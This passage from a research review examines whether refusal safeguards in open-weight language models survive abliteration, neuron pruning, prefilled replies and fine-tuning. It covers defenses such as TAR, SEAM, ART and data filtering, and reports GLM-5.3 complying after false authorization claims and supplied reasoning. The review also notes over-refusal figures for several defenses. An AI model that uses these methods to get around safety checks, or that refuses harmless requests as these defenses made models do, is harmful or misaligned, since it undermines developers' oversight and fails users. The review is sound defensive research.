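This test used the directions that the model had already been trained to do without, and the last five were almost inactive in the finished model. Coalson and Hong also tested removing an average-difference direction and an optimized one separately. The table gives the average attack success rate for the two, in percent. Recovery training, which Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed, uses replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal.

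| Model | Original | Recovery training | DeepRefusal | Coalson and Hong's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 65.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 92.5 | 9.0 | 26.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 92.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 52.0 | 32.5 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

The average hides a weakness in the defended Llama 3 model. It answered none of the requests after the average-difference direction was removed, but 17% after removal of the optimized direction, which came from a better search. Each test also removed only one direction, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker searched the finished model for several and removed them together.

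Recovery training did surprisingly well on three of the four models, although it removes no directions. This suggests that the text of the training examples can also affect how easily refusals can be removed. Extended-refusal training relies on this too. Its example replies describe the subject of the request, explain the harm and decline, instead of giving one stock sentence. In principle, that spreads the refusal over many tokens, so an edit that changes the first few words would leave more of it in place. A model could still learn to produce the whole explanation from one internal signal, and then a longer refusal would be no harder to remove.

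Coalson and Hong's method also reduced the average success rate of six kinds of prompt attack across five models from about 28% to 1.6%. The defended models complied with 76% to 96% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, except Llama 2, which complied with 46%. Over-refusal was a bigger problem with DeepRefusal. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's tests, a Llama 3 model with that defense refused 48% of such requests.

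A model that resists direction removal may still be vulnerable to other attacks. When Coalson and Hong began the reply with a few words of a harmful answer, their defended Llama 3 model continued it 84% to 88% of the time. Its refusals had become much less dependent on one direction, but they still depended heavily on the first few words of the reply.

### Searching the defended model again

Training can move refusals to new neurons, so an attacker's old list of neurons may fail even if the new mechanism is just as concentrated. A fair test must therefore let the attacker search the defended model for the new neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko reran their pruning attack and the two other attacks on each finished model. Ying and colleagues used one scoring method to choose neurons for training and a different one for the main attack, so their models are less likely to have merely learned to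 evade one kind of search.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, tested a more persistent attacker. Their defense locates safety neurons again periodically during training, because a fixed list can go out of date as the weights change. They then gave the attacker the same locating method and let it search and prune the finished model five times. Attack success reached 9% on a Llama 3.1 model with the defense and 83% without it. It was 42% on a model defended with SafeNeuron. When the attacker used a small neural network that could detect more complex patterns, the rates were 5% for NeuronGuard and 33% for SafeNeuron.

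The teams disagree about whether the list needs updating. When Gao and colleagues fixed the list at the start, a single pruning attack succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 4% when they updated it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that one list was enough to protect against the attacks they tried. Their method already searches for neurons in several rounds, which may catch some backups that a single search misses.

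Gao and colleagues' ablations also complicate the explanation, because their defense depends on how its parts work together, and disabling neurons isn't enough by itself. Attack success was still 71% when they trained refusals without disabling any neurons, and 78% when they disabled neurons but didn't keep the model's predictions similar with those neurons on and off.

The mathematical guarantee in *NeuronGuard* doesn't settle the question either. It assumes that an attack can exploit each of s safety neurons with probability α and succeeds if it exploits at least one. The chance of success is then 1 − (1 − α)^s, the same formula as for getting at least one success in s tries at a request.

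Disabling some of the neurons during training lowers s, and therefore the attacker's chance, only until they are turned back on for release. The training is meant to make more neurons support refusals, which raises s. With α at 1%, going from 100 safety neurons to 200 would raise the attacker's chance from 63% to 87%. This redundancy would help only if an attacker had to break many routes, but the proof assumes that breaking one is enough.

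Testing a defense against a single attack can also be misleading. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested Circuit Breaker, a defense that diverts a model's activations when they begin to lead toward harmful output. On the larger Llama model, the first pruning attack scored only 0.16 against it, but the second scored 0.79. Results from several attacks are better evidence, although the attacks tested were mostly existing ones with their usual settings. Ying and colleagues deliberately kept those settings unchanged, which makes the comparison with the original models fair, but a real attacker would adjust them until the attack worked.

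A low score after heavy pruning can also mean that the model no longer works. Ying and colleagues deleted increasing shares of the highest-scoring neurons from a defended 1-billion-parameter Llama model. At 5%, the model gave 18 harmful answers to 313 requests, and another language model judged about two-thirds of its replies to be valid text. At 10%, it judged none of them valid, yet the harm classifier still counted 16 successful attacks. Similar damage could explain some of the low fifteen-round scores for *Addition by Subtraction*, which tested the defended models' general ability only before pruning.

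Such damage still makes the attack less useful, but it doesn't mean the refusals survived. The same experiment suggests that refusals had not spread evenly through the model, since deleting the highest-scoring 5% of neurons produced 18 harmful answers, while deleting a random 5% produced only 2. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko similarly claim only that their models depend less on the neurons originally located, and say they did not measure how widely refusals are spread.

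The pruning tests also examine only part of the network. In both *Addition by Subtraction* and *Mask2Shield*, the disabled neurons and those that the pruning attacks delete are in the MLP blocks. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms* locates safety neurons mainly in the attention layers, so a search there might find a weak point that these tests missed.

The largest omission is fine-tuning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude malicious fine-tuning from the attacks they consider, and Ying and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't retrain the model. But fine-tuning can undo refusals with only a handful of examples. The attacker doesn't have to locate anything, because the gradient of the loss gives the change to make to every weight that supports refusals, however many there are. Methods such as TAR and SEAM try to resist this attack. Spreading refusals across more neurons might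 slow it, but researchers would need to include fine-tuning in their tests to measure by how much.

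## Tests of tamper-resistant training

The papers on defenses that disable safety neurons during training do not test those defenses against fine-tuning. The papers on TAR and SEAM, two prominent defenses against harmful fine-tuning, test whether a model stays safe after someone trains it on harmful examples, but not after someone edits it without training. Both TAR and SEAM change the released weights, so unlike a weight freeze, they still apply after someone downloads the model.

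### How TAR and SEAM work

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. In each round, the developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it on harmful data as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe it has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. A second term keeps the model's ordinary behavior close to where it started:

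loss = a × harm after a simulated attack + b × change on ordinary text

An attack consists of many updates, so calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result would take too much compute. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates the gradients on the attacked copy and applies them directly to the original.

When the team rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next token in hazardous text, which kept the attacker's loss high throughout the attack.

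The main experiments tested hazardous knowledge rather than refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions aren't dangerous themselves, and guessing gives a score of 25%. An undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.5% on the biology questions. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks. Models with four other defenses averaged 61% to 66% after the same attacks. But TAR also cut the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

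TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, average attack success was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach with SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It relies on gradients. A gradient is the list of slopes of the loss for every weight, and each training step moves the weights against it. For a small step on harmful examples,

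change in ordinary loss ≈ −step size × (harmful gradient · ordinary gradient)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive, and training on harmful examples also improves ordinary replies a little. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposing directions. If the product is −6 and the step size is 0.01, each training step on harmful examples raises the ordinary loss by about 0.06, so the model's ordinary replies get worse as it learns to comply with harmful requests.

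A few training steps might not do enough damage, so SEAM also makes harmful answers less likely at the start, forcing an attacker to use more steps to bring them back. A third loss term trains the model to refuse.

SEAM lowered the smaller Llama 2 chat model's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples, using updates of various sizes. Small updates left it mostly safe. The largest updates lowered its average score on the general tests to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them, and its replies were no longer informative.

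The team counted an attack as successful if it raised a harmfulness score above 10% while keeping general ability above 30%. None of the main attacks succeeded. In a separate test on kinds of harm that SEAM hadn't trained on, the weakest attack narrowly succeeded, with harmfulness at 11.7% and general ability at 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the same attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness to 27.1%.

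### Removing refusals without any training

TAR and SEAM are both based on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something, but a chat model usually has the relevant knowledge from pretraining. An attacker can remove its refusal direction without training on harmful examples, so the removal doesn't trigger the damage that SEAM is designed to cause during such training. TAR's simulated attacks don't include this kind of removal either.

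Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They trained their own versions of SEAM and TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then removed the refusal direction from the weights, an edit often called abliteration. They also tried starting the model's reply with a few compliant words. A second language model judged whether the replies were harmful. The table gives attack success rates in percent on BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests.

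| Defense | No attack | Opening words supplied | Refusal direction removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

SEAM gave little protection against the edit. TAR protected better, although the edit still made harmful answers about five times as common. Supplying opening words had little effect on its own in models of this size but more in smaller ones. In a SEAM model with 3 billion parameters, removing the direction led to harmful answers 41% of the time, and adding the opening words raised this to 80%.

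These rates overstate how often a single edited model would give a harmful reply. Kuo and colleagues tried many variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant produced a harmful reply, while the rates without an attack involve no such search. A random fifth of the variants still achieved more than half of the full success rate on average, and a handful chosen in advance using other requests achieved most of it. Against SEAM, even one well-chosen edit achieved most of the full rate on BeaverTails. Against TAR, one edit barely changed the model's behavior, so much of the rise from 5% to 26% came from making many attempts.

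TAR's results also vary within the study. On HarmBench, another set of requests, the main results give TAR an attack success rate of 33% after the edit, but the results by number of attempts give 77% for what appears to be the same full search. SEAM's rates were above 90% on both HarmBench and a third set, so the evidence that SEAM fails is stronger than the evidence for any exact TAR figure.

TAR partly protected the model but made it less capable. On a general knowledge test with four options per question, the undefended model scored 68.0%, SEAM 63.0% and TAR 47.4%. TAR therefore removed almost half of the model's advantage over random guessing, and a weaker model may give fewer harmful answers partly because it is worse at answering anything. SEAM and TAR also refused about 2.5% of harmless instructions, compared with 0.1% for the original model. The attacker's edit changed each model's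 knowledge score by no more than 1.5 points.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reached a similar conclusion with other models. It tested a Qwen model, a Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and a small model with safety built into its pretraining. Harmful replies rose substantially when the researchers combined a malicious system prompt with a supplied opening for the reply, and also when they removed refusals from the models' internal activations.

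### Adding the missing attack to training

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART computes the refusal direction, removes it from a temporary copy of the model, and finds the version of this edit that makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the original weights to make those answers less likely after the edit. ART resembles TAR, but it trains against deletion of the refusal direction instead of simulated fine-tuning.

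The table shows attack success rates in percent on BeaverTails for several versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Defense | Harmful fine-tuning | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67 |

The researchers summarize ART's benefit as a reduction of 10% to 20%. That roughly matches what it adds to SEAM and TAR here, but it has a larger effect, 34 points, on the undefended model. ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, whereas TAR and SEAM have the opposite weakness. Combining TAR and ART worked best overall, but an attacker who removed the direction could still get harmful answers to two-thirds of the requests.

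This experiment used a different setup from the earlier one, and the edit was much more effective against TAR (83%, compared with 26% before). SEAM's small effect on fine-tuning is also surprising given its developers' results. However, SEAM is meant to make the fine-tuned model useless, and attack success doesn't measure general ability.

ART can make a model overcautious. In a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, it cut attack success after the edit from 93% to 49%, but raised refusals of harmless instructions from zero to 11%. Adding ART to TAR in the same model lowered those refusals from 13.5% to 5%, so ART's side effects depend on the training it is combined with.

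### A broader test of fine-tuning attacks

Developers of these defenses usually choose their own attacks, settings and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Eight attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, harmful data, data in several languages, or examples designed to teach a jailbreak. The ninth altered the model's internal representations of the text, but none of the nine removed the refusal direction.

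For each pair of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a difficult knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that limit, some attacks broke the model. One reduced a Qwen3 model's score from 59% to 18%.

Every model's average harm score rose above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90 under the worst attack. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so larger size didn't appear to help.

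Five of the 21 models were versions of a Llama 3 chat model to which other researchers had already added defenses. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the clearest improvement of the five. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but the TAR model also got more answers wrong. CRL, a defense that extends Circuit Breaker, lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it was no better than the undefended model under malicious attacks.

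Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models. Four of the defenses, including CRL, changed the average harm score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two chat models. Two others cut knowledge scores on the Llama models from about 0.4 to below 0.1, yet attacks still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70. TAR reduced the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

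Some defenses worked against a weaker attack that used brief fine-tuning on data that was 2% harmful. After the team tuned a defense called Booster for this attack, it reduced one Qwen3 model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Like freezing weights, Booster could help against accidental damage, but it failed against full-strength fine-tuning, with harm scores of at least 0.82.

*TamperBench* is therefore strong evidence that current refusal defenses don't survive determined fine-tuning. It provides little evidence about deletion, and it leaves out defenses meant to keep a model from having dangerous knowledge.

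### How a test can flatter a safeguard

The gap between TAR's original results and later ones has several causes. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the published tests of TAR's knowledge defense and of RepNoise, which is meant to turn a model's internal representations of harmful text into noise. They used only the kinds of attack that each defense was claimed to resist.

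Chance alone explained much of the apparent resistance to tampering. The original RepNoise tests always presented the training data in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, some runs did almost as much damage as the same attack did to an undefended model. They also repeated three attacks that TAR had reportedly at least partly withstood. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, but the most successful run of each attack raised the model's accuracy on hazardous biology above 60%, close to its level before the defense.

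The success of attacks also depended on software and settings. A widely used training program broke both defenses more reliably than the developers' own code. With TAR, the first few updates of an attack often had enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model and made the attack fail. Starting with smaller updates avoided this and recovered most of the knowledge every time. TAR may therefore have depended partly on making training unstable, which attackers can counter with ordinary methods.

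Even the format of a question could change the result. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, no better than guessing. When the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies, it scored over 45%. A later version fixed this but too often declined to answer harmless biology questions.

An average over many attacks can hide these failures. In the version of the TAR study that Qi, Wei and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. A good average doesn't help much if one attack works, because an attacker can use that one. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare a good claim of durability to a safe's rating, which might certify that the safe resists an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about model weights could likewise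 include the tools and effort that the safeguard has withstood.

### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

A model can fail to answer a question because something blocks the answer or because it never learned the subject. These two failures can look the same from the outside. One way to tell them apart is to train the model on unrelated data. If it then answers correctly, it must already have contained the knowledge, because that data can't have taught it the subject.

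Qi, Wei and colleagues applied this test to both defenses. Training the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on text it was meant to remember, which contained no hazardous biology, largely restored its score on the hazardous questions. So both methods hid knowledge that their developers had meant to remove. Deletion may also expose this knowledge by removing whatever hides it.

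O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning hazardous biology by filtering documents about it from the training data, then pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A first filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. In some versions, a small language model trained on examples labeled by experts then decided which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped this second check and removed about 8% of pretraining documents. All the models trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models didn't get less training. Running both filters took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

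Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a model could score well without knowing any biology. To account for this, the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately without seeing the others.

On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, although it quickly undid Circuit Breaker. TAR and RepNoise had also failed this test.

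The filtered models also resisted direct attempts to teach them hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the other defenses the team tested. The team left out TAR, which it considered too resource-intensive and unreliable.

Deleting components from a filtered model can remove its refusals but can't supply facts the model never learned. An attacker could, however, paste the missing information into the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered hazardous questions well. Adding Circuit Breaker to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Circuit Breaker's protection may not survive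 deletion either, since one pruning attack largely defeated it on a Llama model in Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's tests. O'Brien's team points out that the model adds less danger if the passage is easy to find, because a person could read it directly.

Filtering is also only practical for knowledge that developers can separate from the rest of the training data. Hazardous virology appears in a fairly specialized literature, but a request for five steps to commit fraud can be answered from general knowledge of people, money and paperwork, which no developer could remove without ruining the model. For requests like that, refusals remain the main safeguard in the weights, and the threat that someone will delete them remains.

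### Does missing information guarantee resistance?

A model that lacks some knowledge might still learn it quickly later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts about invented authors in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They used four existing methods to suppress a Qwen model's answers about facts it had never seen, then trained each resulting version on other facts about the same authors. All four versions learned a substantial amount, including those that had scored close to zero before this training.

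Li and colleagues conclude that a defense has to limit how the model learns as well as what it can already do. Their method finds the internal units that respond most when a temporary copy of the model learns forbidden material. It then pushes the inputs to those units far below zero, where the slope of the units' output is close to zero, so further training has less effect. Like TAR and SEAM, the method assumes that the attacker will fine-tune the model.

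Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, published in October, used a mathematical argument to challenge the results of *Deep Ignorance*. Two models can give identical outputs for every input and still learn at different speeds. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights:

output = a × b × input

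Reparameterization rewrites a model's weights without changing what the model computes, but it can change how fast the model learns. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The output equals the input both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. But the slope for each weight depends on the size of the other, and for an input of 1, a small training step changes the output in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second model initially learns about 50 times faster.

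Transformers allow a similar change. Their attention layers multiply two sets of weights, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor doesn't affect the result. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way, then fine-tuned them on hazardous-biology questions for 293 updates. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in percent.

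| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the hazardous documents, look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues argue that the apparent resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the weights happened to represent the model.

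The table doesn't fully support a claim that strong. On new questions, which better reflect knowledge of the subject, the rescaled filtered model was 6 points behind the ordinary unfiltered one, though the gap is uncertain with only three runs. A fair comparison would also give the unfiltered model the scaling at which it learns fastest. The attack also differed, using a few hundred updates on test questions instead of thousands on scientific papers. The mathematical result about rescaling covers only plain gradient descent, so other training algorithms need a separate analysis.

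Rosati and colleagues also make a more general argument, independent of that experiment, that missing information alone can't guarantee slow learning. They describe a model with a single weight, set to zero, whose output is always zero and so contains no information about the right answer. One training step sets the weight to 1, and the model is then always right, because the input already contained all the information it needed. Similarly, a real model trained without text on a hazardous subject may have learned enough ordinary biology to pick it up quickly. The researchers say that this limits what a developer can certify, but that filtering may still be useful.

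The challenge changes little for someone who only deletes components, because rescaling doesn't change the model's answers and helps only in later training. Rosati and colleagues also note that their results don't affect limits on what a model can reveal without training.

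## What has been seen in released models

People outside research labs also remove refusals from open-weight models, and many share the results on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. In May 2026, the site listed over 6,000 models with refusals removed by abliteration, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models for July. That count covers three labels, including the general term "uncensored", so it probably also includes models that lost their refusals through fine-tuning. The two counts therefore don't show how many models people added between May and July.

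Either figure is a tiny share of the roughly 3.19 million models listed on Hugging Face's *Models* page in late October. Models with the three labels made up about 0.2%.

### Uploads, downloads, users and harms

Upload counts are a poor guide to how many different modified models exist. One person can upload the same edited model in several compressed versions, and each may count separately. Uploaders also choose their own labels, so a labeled model may still refuse, and some edited models have no label. The count also misses edited models that people keep on their own computers.

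Among the models trending on Hugging Face in late October, one modified text model had about 1.7 million downloads and another had about 27,000. These figures don't show how many people use a model, because a program may download the same file every time it restarts, and a single copy on a company's server can answer thousands of customers. Gizmodo reports that one company already sells access to a version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese open-weight model, with its refusals removed. Its customers can use the model without downloading anything.

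The number of users doesn't measure how much harm they do. A modified model contributes to a crime only if someone wants to commit one, gets a correct and useful answer, and acts on it. Even then, the model adds little if the same help was easy to find elsewhere. The tenfold rise since 2024 is good evidence that sharing abliterated models has become much more common, but harm could have risen a lot or only a little over the same period.

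### Evidence of use and misuse

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those that lost their safeguards in other ways, according to NPR. NCITE is a consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with support from the US Department of Homeland Security. Its finding doesn't show how people use the models they share.

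The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a message in a chat room for Islamic State supporters from a person who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. The AI security company Alice found an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool that automates abliteration. Several accounts on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography.

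The two forum reports show that some people with harmful aims know about these models and want to use them. They don't show that the models gave correct answers or that anyone used them to carry out an attack. The person in the first report may have been boasting, and "uncensored" could describe a model that never had strong refusals.

Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, worries more about the encouragement models give than the information they provide. Hunter told NPR that some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. Such encouragement could plausibly cause harm even if the model's instructions are useless, and tests that only grade the quality of instructions would miss it. But Hunter was describing how some models reply, and measuring the effect on people would take a different kind of study.

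Modified models also have legitimate uses. Hunter says that law enforcement might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks, and Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research. SC Media reports that some security firms value such models for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Some demand comes from frustration with over-refusal. According to Gizmodo, the company that sells access to the modified GLM-5.3 seems to be aiming at developers who find mainstream models too cautious. The company told Gizmodo that its "uncensored" models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

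Nobody knows how common each kind of use is, because people can run these models on their own computers, where the developer has no record of their requests. After a crime, investigators might find a scam message or malicious software, but the text alone rarely shows which model wrote it, let alone whether someone had edited that model. To find out, they would probably need the person's computer or a confession. Public forums provide some evidence, but they overrepresent people who talk about what they do.

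The same problem makes it hard to interpret a lack of known attacks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, observed that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is some evidence against an immediate wave of large, obvious attacks, but much weaker evidence against small frauds or attacks that take months to prepare or discover.

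### What GLM-5.2 refused as released

Removing refusals matters only if the original model refuses. The most that removal can add on any set of requests is

largest possible rise in compliance = 100% − share of requests the original model already answers

Removal could raise the share of requests answered by up to 95 percentage points in a model that answers 5% of them, but it can't raise the share in a model that already answers them all.

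Tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, show how much refusal depends on the request. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model and ran it without extra filters. One test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks made its replies less detailed.

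GLM-5.2 never refused, however, when the evaluators gave it practical tasks without an openly malicious purpose. In each of ten tasks, it had up to 300 messages to develop an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Defenders also write exploits to learn how serious a flaw is, so a model can't tell from the task alone whether the user plans an attack.

The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Abliteration could not have made GLM-5.2 more compliant on SaferAI's tasks, but it could have on CAISI's openly malicious requests. The two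 evaluators' results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, didn't state a harmful purpose.

CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because the results cover only what prompts can achieve.

Other evaluators have also found few refusals to overcome. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the evaluators got past this by retrying a few times.

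### GLM-5.3 before and after removal

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed releasing its weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to every downloaded copy.

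Anthropic then tested how well the refusals held up. Its paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of trials in a simulated setting. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) breaks down Anthropic's results by method, with 50 trials per method.

| Method | Trials in which GLM-5.3 complied | Access needed |
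|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the attack is an authorized exercise | 32 of 50 | Text prompts |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 46 of 50 | Control over how the model runs |
| Removing refusals from the weights | 50 of 50 | The weights |

The false claim alone worked in almost two-thirds of the trials. Removing refusals worked in all 50 trials and the supplied reasoning worked in 46, a difference that could be chance. The true compliance rate with refusals removed could also be below 100%, since a model that complied 94% of the time would comply in all 50 independent trials in about one experiment out of 20.

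Anthropic also tested both models on clearly harmful requests. The original model refused over 90% of them, and the edited model refused 2% to 12%, with no loss of accuracy on science questions. The edited model's full compliance in the simulated trials therefore did not extend to every harmful request. Stokel-Walker found a similar figure in a Hugging Face advertisement for a modified GLM-5.3, whose creator claims it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

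According to Vonk, editing GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Small models are much cheaper to modify. Schwartz told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do work that used to require a senior data scientist, and an automated tool can take only a few minutes. The cost of editing GLM-5.3 matters less once someone shares the result, and modified versions were online within days of the model's release. Running one still takes data-center hardware, which people can rent.

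Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, as Vonk points out, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the dangers of open weights. The company also reports that none of these attacks worked on its own safeguarded models. This is partly because Anthropic's interface doesn't let users write the model's reasoning or change its weights. Claude refused the false claim, which is the fairest comparison of the three because it needs only text.

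### Why capability matters

A compliant model is dangerous only to the extent that it can do what the user asks. A simple estimate multiplies the two:

extra working answers = number of requests × rise in compliance × share of answers that work

Suppose abliteration raises compliance from 10% to 95% in two models, a weak one whose answers work 1% of the time and a stronger one whose answers work 12% of the time. Over 100 requests, the edit gives the user less than one extra working answer from the weak model and about ten from the stronger one. The edit is roughly twelve times as useful on the stronger model, although the attack success rate is the same for both.

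GLM-5.3 is good enough at hacking for this to matter. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, it built a complete exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), according to Vonk. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. On 100 tasks with other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in 0%.

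Other evaluators also found a jump in ability between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

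These results come from controlled environments. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company.

### The gap between open and closed models

Evaluators often measure how far an open-weight model is behind closed models by comparing its release date with that of a closed model that performs about as well. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

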